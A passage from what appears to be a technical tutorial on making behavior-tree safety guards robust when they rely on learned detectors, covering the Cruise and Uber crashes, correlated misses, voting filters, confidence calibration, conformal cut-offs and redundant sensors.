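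The software had also lost track of her before the impact. It had first detected her 38 seconds earlier and tracked her across the road, but its classification became intermittent within a second of the other car hitting her. The taxi sent its brake command only a quarter of a second before contact, when it detected occupied space ahead without identifying what was there. Exponent calculated that a command half a second earlier, just as she landed in the lane, would have avoided the collision, yet it concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable. Koopman considers the late braking a shortcoming and describes the car's behavior as consistent with "forgetting" a pedestrian, but he lists the response to an unidentified obstacle as something that went right. A guard that checks whether anything occupies the path can still work when the classifier can no longer identify the object.

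Ordinary driving was unlikely to expose the error in advance. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur with this subsystem once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company's cars had driven a little over 5 million miles by then, so the expected number of such collisions was between 0.05 and 0.5. Cruise later updated the software and stated that the updated car would have stayed still.

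### Is this ordinary sensor failure?

None of this is specific to learned models. Behavior trees have always depended on the accuracy of their conditions. A battery gauge stuck at 60% would also give its guard a wrong answer, every node would return a legitimate status, and the log would match that of a healthy battery. Two of the four causes above, the stale answer and the guard that the tick never reaches, do not involve learning.

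An error in a battery gauge is easier to find than one in a learned detector. The gauge measures a single quantity, so engineers can test it over its full range, and a separate check can flag a reading that has not changed for an hour while the motors have been drawing current. For a camera and a detector, the usual hardware and software checks confirm that images arrive, that the process is running and that results appear on time. All of these checks can pass while the model gives a clearly visible person a score of 0.31. Every component is working, but the model has learned a mapping from images to answers that is wrong for this image, and no one can test it on every image it might receive. Such errors can occur even without sensors. In one *BehaVerify* experiment, a neural network received exact grid coordinates and still chose moves that left a simulated drone stuck.

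Safety engineers call a design functionally insufficient when it falls short even though every part works as specified. Koopman applies the term to the Cruise collision because Exponent found no faults. The lidar had a poor view of the pedestrian, though her legs were visible in the side camera, so the collision is not a clean example of a model failing on a clear input.

Learned detectors differ from conventional sensors partly in degree. A laser scanner in perfect working order can also miss a glass door, and no hardware check would reveal this. But the miss follows from the scanner's physics, and the manufacturer can warn users about glass. Nobody can write a complete list of the clothes, postures and lighting conditions that will cause a trained detector to miss someone, so a passed self-test is weak evidence that a learned guard will work.

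## Miss rates over repeated ticks and the cost of filtering

A detector's test report usually gives its miss rate per image. A guard receives many images of the same person, so the robot may still stop in time even if the detector misses the person in some of them. For safety, the more useful figure is the encounter miss rate, which is the chance that the guard does not select the safety branch during an encounter in time for stopping to help. The per-image rate is not enough to calculate the encounter rate, which also depends on whether the misses are spread over many people or concentrated on a few.

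### From images to encounters

Suppose the warehouse robot now has a faster detector that writes a fresh result for each of ten ticks a second. A person is visible for one second before it is too late to brake, and the detector misses people in 10% of images. If the misses are independent, the chance that all ten results are misses is

0.1^10 = 1 in 10 billion.

Now suppose the detector never finds 2% of people, perhaps because they are crouching or wear clothes unlike any in the training images. The other 98% account for the remaining misses, so the detector misses each of them in about 8.2% of images. The per-image miss rate is unchanged:

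0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.082 ≈ 0.10.

The encounter miss rate, however, is

0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.082^10 ≈ 0.02.

The guard now misses one person in fifty, which is 200 million times the rate under independence. A test that only counts missed images would give the same result in both cases.

Misses can also persist for only part of an encounter. Suppose 10% of images are still misses, but the chance of a miss right after another miss is c. The chance of ten misses in a row is then 0.1 × c^9, which is about 0.02% if c is 0.5 and almost 4% if c is 0.9.

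These figures assume that one detection is enough to stop the robot. In the reactive tree it is not, because the next miss makes PersonNear? return Failure, which halts Stop and ticks Drive again. With a miss rate of 8.2%, the tree would tick Drive about once in every twelve ticks while the robot is braking.

*The missing link* (2021) describes how to build a safety case for the perception system of an automated car. It uses the term "linking expression" for a formula that bounds the probability of a dangerous sequence of errors using the probabilities of single-frame errors. The formula may differ between driving conditions, since conditions can change how errors follow one another.

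### How long detectors stay wrong

Software that tracks objects through video often assumes that each detection is independent of the last. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) calls this unrealistic for complex detectors that update frequently, because detections at nearby times are "highly correlated". In *Model-based Multi-object Visual Tracking* (2025), Krejčí, Kost and colleagues fitted the standard model to pedestrian videos and estimated that the detector found a given pedestrian in only 52.9% of frames, though they also found that the model as a whole did not match the data. Their estimate includes people who are mostly hidden, and someone behind a parked car tends to stay hidden for many frames.

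Recent evidence on how long misses persist is mostly indirect. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a scene from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, in which the detector missed a vehicle directly ahead for 38 frames. If these are the dataset's annotated frames, which come twice a second, the miss lasted about 19 seconds. Independent misses at 10% per frame would practically never produce such a run. A gentle lane change would have avoided this vehicle, so the long miss did not necessarily put anyone in danger.

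Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, studied misses across 150 nuScenes scenes. In about 15% of frames, the detector missed or badly misplaced at least one road user in the corridor ahead. They trained a monitor to recognize these frames from the detector's internal activations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the monitor scored 0.692 for the current frame and 0.687 for a frame 1.5 seconds later. The second score would be very unlikely if misses were scattered at random over the recordings. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that persistent errors may contribute to this result, but the monitor may also have learned to recognize difficult scenes. The study's labels do not show whether the detector kept missing the same object.

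The outcome depends on how long each gap in detection lasts as well as on how many frames the detector misses. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle. Collisions became rarer as the detection rate rose, but only up to a rate of about 75%. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker loses the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash.

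### Counting encounters

Because the correlation is usually unknown, it is safer to measure the encounter miss rate directly. Safety engineers have long estimated a similar quantity, the probability of failure on demand, for equipment that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) explains this method before applying it to language models. The method starts from an operational profile, which describes the demands that a system will meet in use and how often each occurs. The probability of failure on demand is the total probability of the demands on which the system fails.

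For PersonNear?, one demand is one encounter. If encounters fall into types, with p_k the share of type k and m_k its encounter miss rate, then

encounter miss rate = Σ p_k × m_k.

Suppose 90% of encounters are with people in clear view, 8% with people who are crouching and 2% with people who are partly hidden. If the guard misses 0.1%, 2% and 30% of these encounters respectively, the total is

0.90 × 0.001 + 0.08 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.0085, or 0.85%.

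Most of the misses come from the rarest type of encounter. In a second warehouse, where crouching and partly hidden people are twice as common, the same guard would miss 1.6% of encounters.

The shares are themselves estimates, so *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) combines failure rates for each type of demand with an uncertain operational profile, although it applies the method to language-model agents. *CUBICS* (2026) estimates a perception component's failure rate separately for combinations of rain, wind and time of day. Its evaluation uses simulated data with known failure rates, so it tests the estimation method and not a real detector. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) also uses an operational profile in its reliability model for classifiers, but the model estimates the probability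 of a wrong answer per random input. Applying it to a guard would still need an expression that converts this probability into one per encounter.

Correlation also reduces how much evidence a test provides, as with the 16 recorded failures that Ahmad and colleagues repeated ten times each. Ten images of each of 300 people count as only 300 encounters, so even with no misses, the miss rate per encounter could still be about 1%.

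False alarms need a different unit because they can occur at any time, not only during encounters. Zhao notes that engineers usually assess continuously operating systems by their failure rate over time. For the warehouse robot, a natural unit is false alarms per hour.

### Requiring several detections

If the detector reports a person on 1% of ticks when nobody is there, ten ticks a second give about 360 false alarms an hour. Few warehouses would accept this many interruptions. A common remedy is to act only after three consecutive detections. If the errors are independent, the rate falls to

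36,000 × 0.01^3 ≈ 0.04 an hour,

or about one false alarm a day.

The third detection comes at least 0.2 seconds after the first, and a robot moving at 2 metres a second covers 0.4 metres in that time. The average delay is slightly longer, about 0.26 seconds at a 10% miss rate, because each miss restarts the count.

The filter has to count new detector results rather than ticks. In the earlier setup, the detector writes only twice a second, so a filter that counted ticks would count each false detection ten times. Waiting for three separate results adds a delay of at least one second, or 2 metres of travel.

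Correlation also makes the three-detection rule less effective against false alarms. Suppose the detector mistakes coats on hooks for people, and each mistake lasts one second as the robot passes. The same 1% rate then amounts to 36 mistakes an hour, each ten results long, and the rule removes none of them. Even if only a tenth of the false detections come from coats, the robot still stops 3.6 times an hour, about a hundred times the rate under independence. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics* describes three false detections in its nuScenes scene. One lasted 24 frames and the other two three frames each, so the rule would have let all three through.

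### Voting over time and hysteresis

The three-detection rule is a strict case of k-of-n voting, which reports a hazard if at least k of the last n results are detections. For the example with ten results per encounter, the rates are:

| Rule | Encounter miss rate, independent misses | Encounter miss rate, 2% never detected | False alarms per hour, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 in 10 billion | 2.0% | 360 |
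| 2 of 3 | 1 in 430,000 | 2.0% | 7 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 in 190 | 2.3% | 0.04 |

For a given n, a higher k reduces false alarms but increases misses. A 1-of-3 rule holds each detection for two more results. If errors are independent, this lowers the chance that the guard fails to report a visible person on a given tick from 10% to 0.1%, but raises the share of ticks with false alarms from 1% to about 3%. No voting rule helps if the detector never finds a particular person.

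The effects are reversed in a permission guard. Requiring three consecutive "clear" results before the robot may drive reduces misses and increases false alarms, because a single "not clear" result stops the robot.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, applies voting to a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. The detector has time to process 12 images of the sign and must detect it in at least six. The safety target is fewer than 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations. Assuming that misses are independent across images, Pai concludes that a per-image miss rate of at most 10% meets the target. By the same formula, the warning would fail about 0.5 times in 10,000 operations at a 10% miss rate.

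Pai acknowledges that successive camera images are not independent. He argues that the binomial formula is still suitable for setting the requirements, but that verifying that the system meets them requires realistic image sequences. That check is essential because a detector that never recognized 1% of signs could still meet the 10% per-image limit, yet it would miss at least 100 signs in 10,000, fifty times the target. Showing at 95% confidence that the system meets the target would take about 15,000 independent sign encounters without a miss.

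Hysteresis uses separate rules for switching an alarm on and off. *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation for Pedestrian Navigation* (2025) requires a minimum number of consecutive detections before a warning starts and a minimum number of consecutive frames without a predicted collision before it ends. A longer wait at the start reduces false alarms but delays the response and can cause misses. A longer wait at the end keeps the warning on through short gaps in detection but prolongs false alarms. In the warehouse robot, this second wait would prevent a single miss from restarting Drive during braking. Hysteresis improved the pedestrian warnings in all five experiments, but the gain was small on real camera data without manual annotations, where noisy depth estimates split objects or swapped their identities.

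A filter can also lengthen a gap in detection. *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video, addresses "detector flicker", in which the detector's confidence in a visible object briefly falls below the threshold. If the software deletes the object after one miss and then requires several detections to confirm it again, the object stays missing after the detector has recovered. *Albireo* therefore keeps a confirmed object through up to two consecutive misses and predicts its position. A delay in confirming an object again can be dangerous on the road. In simulations of attacks on a car's lidar, *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) found that braking started 0.6 seconds late on average when the vehicle ahead disappeared for more than 0.4 seconds and the controller treated it as new on its return.

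### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. No public evidence shows that a behavior tree controlled the car, but its software lost history and included a deliberate delay. In its final report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

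| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown object | alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
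| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The sensors tracked the woman until the crash. But each time her classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not recognize that she was steadily crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and began what Uber called action suppression. It held back braking for one second, or until the human operator took over, while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. The car travelled about 19 metres during that second. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme maneuvers. The operator was looking down when the delay began, and the software did not alert her.

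When the second was over, the car still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits. Its software was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) right before it hit her.

The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The one-second suppression period also began too late to explain the whole failure, because avoiding the collision by then required harder braking than the software allowed. The software had already been detecting the woman for 4.4 seconds without predicting that she would cross the car's path. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only reduce the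 severity of a collision.

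## Confidence thresholds

In the earlier trace, the detector gave the person in the aisle scores of 0.31, 0.22, 0.38 and 0.44 while there was still time to brake. With a threshold of 0.2 instead of 0.5, Stop would have started at 4 metres and prevented the collision. Lowering the threshold is the simplest way to reduce misses, but it also makes the robot stop for more coats and shadows.

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is and on what the score means. A detector's score usually describes one box in the image, but the guard needs the probability that someone is within braking distance. Suppose for now that the model outputs this probability, p.

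### The cost rule

Let C_miss be the cost of a miss and C_fa the cost of a false alarm, and count correct decisions as free. If the guard selects the safety branch, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fa. If it selects the normal task, the expected cost is p × C_miss. The safety branch is therefore cheaper when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_fa, or p > C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss).

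A threshold of 0.5 is right only if a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful. If a miss is 999 times as harmful, the threshold should be 0.001, and the robot should stop even when the aisle is 99.8% likely to be empty.

The rule treats each decision as the only one. While the person is still far away, a later image may correct a miss, so a miss is less serious than a collision. A miss on the last result before it is too late to brake is as serious as a collision.

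The probability must also reflect how common hazards are where the robot operates. Suppose half of the training images show a person in the way, but only one in 1,000 images from the warehouse does. An image that scores 0.5 is equally typical of both classes, so in the warehouse the probability of a person is still one in 1,000. The cut-off of 0.001 therefore corresponds to a model score of 0.5. If an engineer compared the raw score with 0.001 instead, the robot would hardly move.

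### Calibration at low probabilities

Calibration is the agreement between a model's probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model assigns a hazard probability of 0.2 to each image in a large set, about 20% of those images show a hazard. Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error. They group predictions by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

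This summary is of little use for checking a cut-off of 0.001. With ten groups of equal width, every probability from 0 to 0.1 falls into the same group. If the model assigns 0.0001 to images where the true probability is 0.002, the gap is only 0.0019, but the guard makes the wrong decision on all of them. Checking calibration near 0.001 takes a lot of data. Ten thousand independent images with probabilities near 0.001 would contain only about ten people, which is enough to estimate the true rate to within a factor of about two.

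A guard also needs a model that ranks hazards above empty scenes, which good calibration alone does not ensure. If people are in the way in 5% of images, a model that always outputs 0.05 is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish an occupied aisle from an empty one. A common measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

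Engineers can often improve calibration after training. In temperature scaling, they divide the model's raw outputs by a constant, chosen on held-out data, before converting them to probabilities. For a detector with a single score, this changes the scores but not the order in which they rank the images. If the model gives a crouching person a lower score than most empty aisles, any threshold low enough to catch that person will also stop the robot in most empty aisles, even after rescaling.

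Distribution shift makes such confident errors more likely. A detector calibrated in daylight may assign a probability of 0.0001 to a person at dusk, which is low enough to pass even the strict cut-off of 0.001.

### Confidence in vision-language models

A vision-language model provides two confidence signals. Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer, and Kelley's CompletionCondition can write it to the blackboard. Stated confidence is a number the model is prompted to include in its reply.

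*Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in seven models on six sets of multiple-choice questions about images. Here the AUROC is the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. MMBench tests general image understanding, and MMMU-Pro has much harder questions from many academic subjects.

| Model and test | Calibration error, token | Calibration error, stated | AUROC, token | AUROC, stated |
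|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MMBench | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMBench | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMMU-Pro | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| InternVL2.5-4B, MMMU-Pro | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.78 |

On MMBench and two other general tests, token probability ranked answers better than stated confidence did in all seven models, although GPT-4o's stated confidence was slightly better calibrated on all three. On MMMU-Pro, the ranking reversed for several open models, and InternVL2.5-4B tended to assign higher token probabilities to its wrong answers than to its correct ones.

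Dang and colleagues also combined both signals in a small statistical model fitted to labelled examples. For InternVL3.5-8B on one test, this reduced the calibration error from 0.20 to 0.07 but raised the AUROC only from 0.70 to 0.73. The AUROC fell for some other models. The seven main models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested two small open models on 100 food photographs, both clean and with six kinds of damage at three levels of severity. Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. Under severe glare, where it made 13 errors, its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.69 for its stated confidence. The other model, SmolVLM, rarely produced a usable number when asked for its confidence.

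Both signals failed in severe low light. Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly worse than guessing among four options, but its token confidence fell by only 0.057 and its stated confidence by 0.029. Temperature scaling, with the constant chosen on clean images, reduced the calibration error on clean images from 0.090 to 0.002 but increased it in severe low light from 0.650 to 0.756. The study is small and used artificially darkened photographs, but both models failed similarly. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the model runs, since a threshold on its output cannot detect this failure.

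*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) gives further reason to distrust stated confidence. It reports that stated confidence changes little when researchers replace or remove the reasoning that led to an answer, and that training for better calibration can even weaken the link between confidence and reasoning. However, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that studies of text-only models disagree about whether stated confidence or token probabilities are the better signal. It finds that the result can depend on how researchers compare the two, even for the same answers.

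Token probability is a better starting point for a guard than stated confidence, provided that the designer tests it on the guard's own question and images. Stated confidence can also be too coarse for a cut-off of 0.001. If a model gives whole percentages and answers "no person" with 99% confidence, the implied hazard probability is 1%, ten times the cut-off, so the robot could drive only when the model reported 100% confidence.

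### Setting the cut-off from hazard examples

Conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, can set a cut-off without calibrated probabilities because it uses only the ranking of scores. An engineer could use it to limit the alarm guard's miss rate to 5%.

1. Collect 99 encounters with people in the robot's way, none of them used to train the detector.
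2. Give each encounter one score. If a single detection makes the robot stop and stay stopped, use the highest score that the detector produces before it is too late to brake. If it finds nothing, the score is 0.
3. Sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest.
4. Set the cut-off at the fifth-lowest score, and select the safety branch whenever a score reaches the cut-off.

This works because the score of a new encounter from the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99. It falls below the cut-off only if it takes one of the five lowest places, which has a probability of at most 5/100. In general, with n examples and a target miss rate of α, the cut-off is the k-th lowest score, where k is α × (n + 1) rounded down.

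Suppose the five lowest scores are 0.02, 0.05, 0.06, 0.09 and 0.12. The cut-off is then 0.12, and the robot in the trace would stop at the first result, 0.31. For a permission guard, the engineer would collect blocked paths and rank them by their "clear" scores. The robot could drive only if the "clear" score for its current path was above the fifth-highest of these.

Using one score per encounter also accounts for misses that persist from image to image. A person the detector never finds counts as one low-scoring encounter, so nobody has to estimate how misses depend on each other.

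A stricter target needs more examples. For a miss rate of 0.1%, the chance that a new hazard scores below every example must be at most 1/1,000, so the engineer needs at least 999 hazard encounters. With exactly 999, the cut-off is the lowest score among them. If one of the 999 people was almost entirely behind a rack, that encounter alone could push the cut-off so low that the robot stops in most empty aisles.

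Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method from misses to losses of different sizes. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, their rule requires

(misses among the n examples + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 allows for the guard missing the next hazard. With 99 examples and a 5% target, the guard may miss four of them, so the threshold is again the fifth-lowest score. In one experiment on images of the gut, the loss was the share of a growth's pixels that a model missed. With 1,000 calibration images and a 10% target, the average loss over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%.

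A guard's loss could similarly depend on the speed at which the robot hits someone. The rule requires that a more cautious setting never increases the loss in any single case. This condition might fail if stopping more often led to a forklift hitting the robot from behind. Without it, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces the condition with a weaker one, stability, which roughly means that a single example has little effect on the chosen setting.

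### Warning systems for drivers and grasping robots

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) uses conformal prediction to bound the miss rate of warning systems. The system predicts what will happen without a warning and converts the prediction into a safety score, such as the distance to the nearest car. It then compares this score with those of past situations that turned out to be unsafe, and warns unless the new situation looks safer than nearly all of them.

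The method needs at least 19 unsafe examples for a 5% target, and Luo and colleagues recommend about 30 to keep false alarms low. They compare this with a standard statistical bound, which needs about 600 examples to show with 95% confidence that a fixed cut-off meets the target. The comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because 59 independent examples are enough to show this with the same confidence if the cut-off misses none of them.

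They also prove that if a warning system uses only the ranking of scores and guarantees a miss rate of ε from T unsafe examples, its false alarm rate is at least 1 − (1 + T) × ε. With only 99 examples and a guaranteed miss rate of 0.1%, the system would raise an alarm in at least 90% of safe situations.

In the driving experiment, an existing model predicted the paths of road users in nuScenes and a Lyft dataset. With 50 to 70 unsafe examples for calibration on nuScenes, the miss rate averaged over 100 random splits stayed within the bound, and the false alarm rate was well below 1%. Both datasets supply labelled positions for the road users, so these results provide little evidence about cases where a detector fails to detect a car.

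In the second experiment, a robot picked up objects while a neural network estimated the probability that each grasp would succeed. The system had to warn of failures. With a target miss rate of 5%, it missed 5% of failures and raised false alarms on 11% of good grasps. With a target of 10%, it missed 10% of failures and raised false alarms on 4% of good grasps.

When Luo and colleagues then replaced the network's estimate with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within the bound, but the system raised false alarms on 90% to 95% of good grasps. The guarantee therefore does not depend on the quality of the model, and a poor model only makes the robot stop more often. In the earlier example of a detector that never finds 2% of people, a 1% miss target would require lowering the cut-off to the scores the detector gives empty aisles.

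### What the 5% refers to

The 5% is an average over possible sets of calibration examples. If many warehouses each collected 99 encounters and followed the four steps, their true miss rates would average about 5%, but about one warehouse in ten would have a rate above 8%. An engineer who wants 95% confidence that a particular warehouse stays below 5% should use the second-lowest score instead of the fifth-lowest.

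The guarantee also averages over kinds of hazard. If 4% of encounters are with crouching people, a guard could miss all of them and about 1% of the rest and still have a total miss rate of 5%. That figure would badly understate the risk to a worker who often crouches to reach low shelves.

A remedy is to calibrate a separate threshold for each kind of hazard. Because the kind of hazard is not known in advance, the guard has to use the most cautious of these thresholds. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this choice keeps each kind within its own target error rate. The method requires at least 19 examples of each kind for a 5% target and 999 for a 0.1% target, and it protects only against the kinds that have been listed.

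Misses can also cluster in time or across a fleet. Luo and colleagues argue that this matters little to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one dangerous situation, but may matter to a company with many vehicles. They found no sign of strong clustering in the driving data, but they had sampled one trajectory per scene and shuffled the scenes, which would remove most clustering within a scene.

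### A robot that changes what it sees

The calibration steps assume that the new encounter comes from the same conditions as the other 99. This assumption, formally called exchangeability, means that every order of the 100 encounters is equally likely. Independent encounters from one unchanging warehouse satisfy the assumption. A new uniform, a broken lamp or a second site can violate it.

The robot's own behavior can also make new encounters differ from the recorded ones. Suppose an engineer records 99 encounters with the cut-off at 0.5 and then lowers it to 0.12. The robot now stops more readily, and workers who notice this start crossing closer in front of it. These encounters are shorter and show the workers at odd angles, so the scores differ from the recorded ones. Recalibrating on the new encounters changes the cut-off, which may change the workers' behavior again. A learned policy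 in Drive can cause similar shifts as training changes the robot's routes.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025) tested this problem in a simulation of a car and a pedestrian. The car predicts the pedestrian's path and keeps a safety margin around it, which should contain the true path in 90% of runs. The pedestrian moves away from the car, but the prediction ignores this. When the margin was calibrated on pedestrians who did not react to the car, it contained almost none of the true paths. Recalibrating after each change in the car's plan also failed in the early rounds, and coverage recovered only once the plan had settled. These failures were not necessarily collisions, since the pedestrian was moving away.

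Their solution adds an allowance to the margin before each new plan:

new margin = latest calibrated margin + β × size of the change in the car's plan.

Here β is a limit on how strongly a change in the plan can affect the pedestrian's path. With this allowance, coverage stayed at the 90% target. In a second simulation, with five other drones, the coverage of the simpler methods did not collapse, because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions among similar drones and hardly changed their behavior when the robot changed its plan.

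The method requires knowing or estimating β and starting with a margin that is already safe. Both are hard with real pedestrians. A guard would also need a limit on how much a detector's score can fall when a person moves differently, and no such limit is apparent for a detector whose score may drop sharply when someone bends down.

Angelopoulos and colleagues relax exchangeability differently, by giving more weight to the kinds of calibration examples that are more common in deployment than in the calibration set. If the second warehouse has twice as many partly hidden people, calibration examples with partly hidden people count about twice as much. This works if the engineer knows the new proportions and if each kind of hazard still looks the same.

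If the new encounter is independent of the calibration set, an unknown shift can raise the miss rate by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. A distance of 0.01 could raise a 5% miss rate to 6%, which may be tolerable, but it could raise a 0.1% miss rate to 1.1%, eleven times the target.

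Another option is to keep adjusting the cut-off during operation. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the guarantee of one such method, AdaptNC, covers only the long-run average of errors. A guard could meet such a guarantee and still miss several people in its first week. The adjustment also requires data on the guard's misses, which the log of a behavior tree does not record.

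A human observer can supply some of this information. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), a person watches the robot run its policy and stops it when a situation looks unsafe, for instance when a collision seems imminent. The stopped runs become the hazard examples. To limit distribution shift, the researchers recommend matching starting positions and speeds to those expected in use. For the warehouse robot, this would mean recording encounters at its normal speed and routes, and repeating the calibration whenever either changes.

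## Redundant checks

If a detector scores a person no higher than an empty aisle, no threshold can detect that person without also causing a false alarm on the empty aisle. A second detector may still find the person if it misses different people. A behavior tree can combine detectors with its standard nodes, and the choice of node determines whether the combination reduces misses or false alarms.

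### Combining detectors in a tree

Suppose the warehouse robot has a lidar as well as a camera, with a separate trained detector for each. In an alarm guard, a Fallback over the hazard conditions makes one alarm enough:

`Fallback[ Sequence[ Fallback[ PersonByCamera?, PersonByLidar? ], Stop ], Drive ]`

The robot now drives towards a person only if both detectors miss them. A permission guard achieves the same with a Sequence over clearance conditions:

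`Fallback[ Sequence[ ClearByCamera?, ClearByLidar?, Drive ], Stop ]`

Swapping the node types reverses the effect. With a Sequence over the hazard conditions, or a Fallback over the clearance conditions, the robot keeps driving if even one detector misses the hazard.

To combine the checks by vote, the designer can use a Parallel node, which in the textbook version returns Success once a chosen number of its children succeed. With three hazard conditions and a threshold of two, the robot stops if any two detectors report a person.

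The table treats each encounter and each trip down an empty aisle as a single decision. Each detector misses 5% of people and raises a false alarm on 1% of empty trips, and all errors are independent.

| The robot stops if | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| the only detector reports a person | 5% | 1% |
| either of two does | 0.25% | 2.0% |
| both of two do | 9.8% | 0.01% |
| any of three does | 0.013% | 3.0% |
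| two of three do | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| all three do | 14% | 0.0001% |

The two-of-three vote produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a single detector. If misses matter far more than false alarms, the either-of-two rule is the better choice, because it has about a third of the vote's misses and needs one fewer detector.

With the inner Fallback, the tree does not tick the lidar condition when the camera condition returns Success, so engineers have no lidar result in the log for that tick. A Parallel node with a threshold of one ticks both conditions and stops the robot in the same cases. Its log also shows when the detectors disagree, and each disagreement identifies a recording in which one of them was wrong.

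### Correlated misses

The 0.25% in the table is 5% of 5%, which holds only if the two detectors miss people independently. Let p be the miss rate of each detector and r the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both detectors always miss the same people. Then

P(both miss) = p² + r × p × (1 − p).

With p = 5% and r = 0.3, this gives 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.0475 = 0.01675, or about 1.7%. That is almost seven times the 0.25% expected if the misses were independent. Once the camera detector has missed someone, the lidar detector misses the same person about one time in three instead of one time in twenty.

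This problem remains even with better detectors. When p is small, p² is negligible and the pair's miss rate is roughly r × p. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) point out in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* that even a correlation of 0.01 limits the improvement over a single detector to a factor of about 100. If each detector misses 0.1% of people and r is 0.3, the pair misses 0.03%, which is 300 times the one in a million expected under independence.

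*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) studies voting among computer programs and measures the fraction of the gain expected under independence that voting achieves. For the two detectors, this fraction is 1 − r, or 70%, but the missing 30% of the gain accounts for most of the remaining misses.

The size of r depends on what the detectors have in common. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to classify handwritten letters and small photographs. When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for photographs. Training them on separate images lowered it to about 0.58 and 0.65, while an extra layer or different starting weights made almost no difference. At a correlation of 0.58, two detectors that each miss 5% would jointly miss 3%. A special training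 objective could bring the average correlation down to zero, but it also made the individual networks worse.

These were simple classifiers, and adding one layer changes the design only slightly. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compared seven object detectors on images from a driving simulator. One of them, YOLOv8n, was wrong on 19% of objects, counting false detections as objects. YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n, which is from the same family, were both wrong on 16%, while YOLOv8n and FCOS, which has a different architecture, were both wrong on 8%. Extra cameras helped less than extra models. Five different models on one image shared errors on 4% of objects, compared with 10% for one model on images from five cameras mounted within 60 centimetres of the centre.

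A camera and a lidar differ from each other more than two models do. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a separate detector for each sensor on nuScenes recordings and checked which of 187,544 labelled objects each detector found. The last two columns below are derived from their figures.

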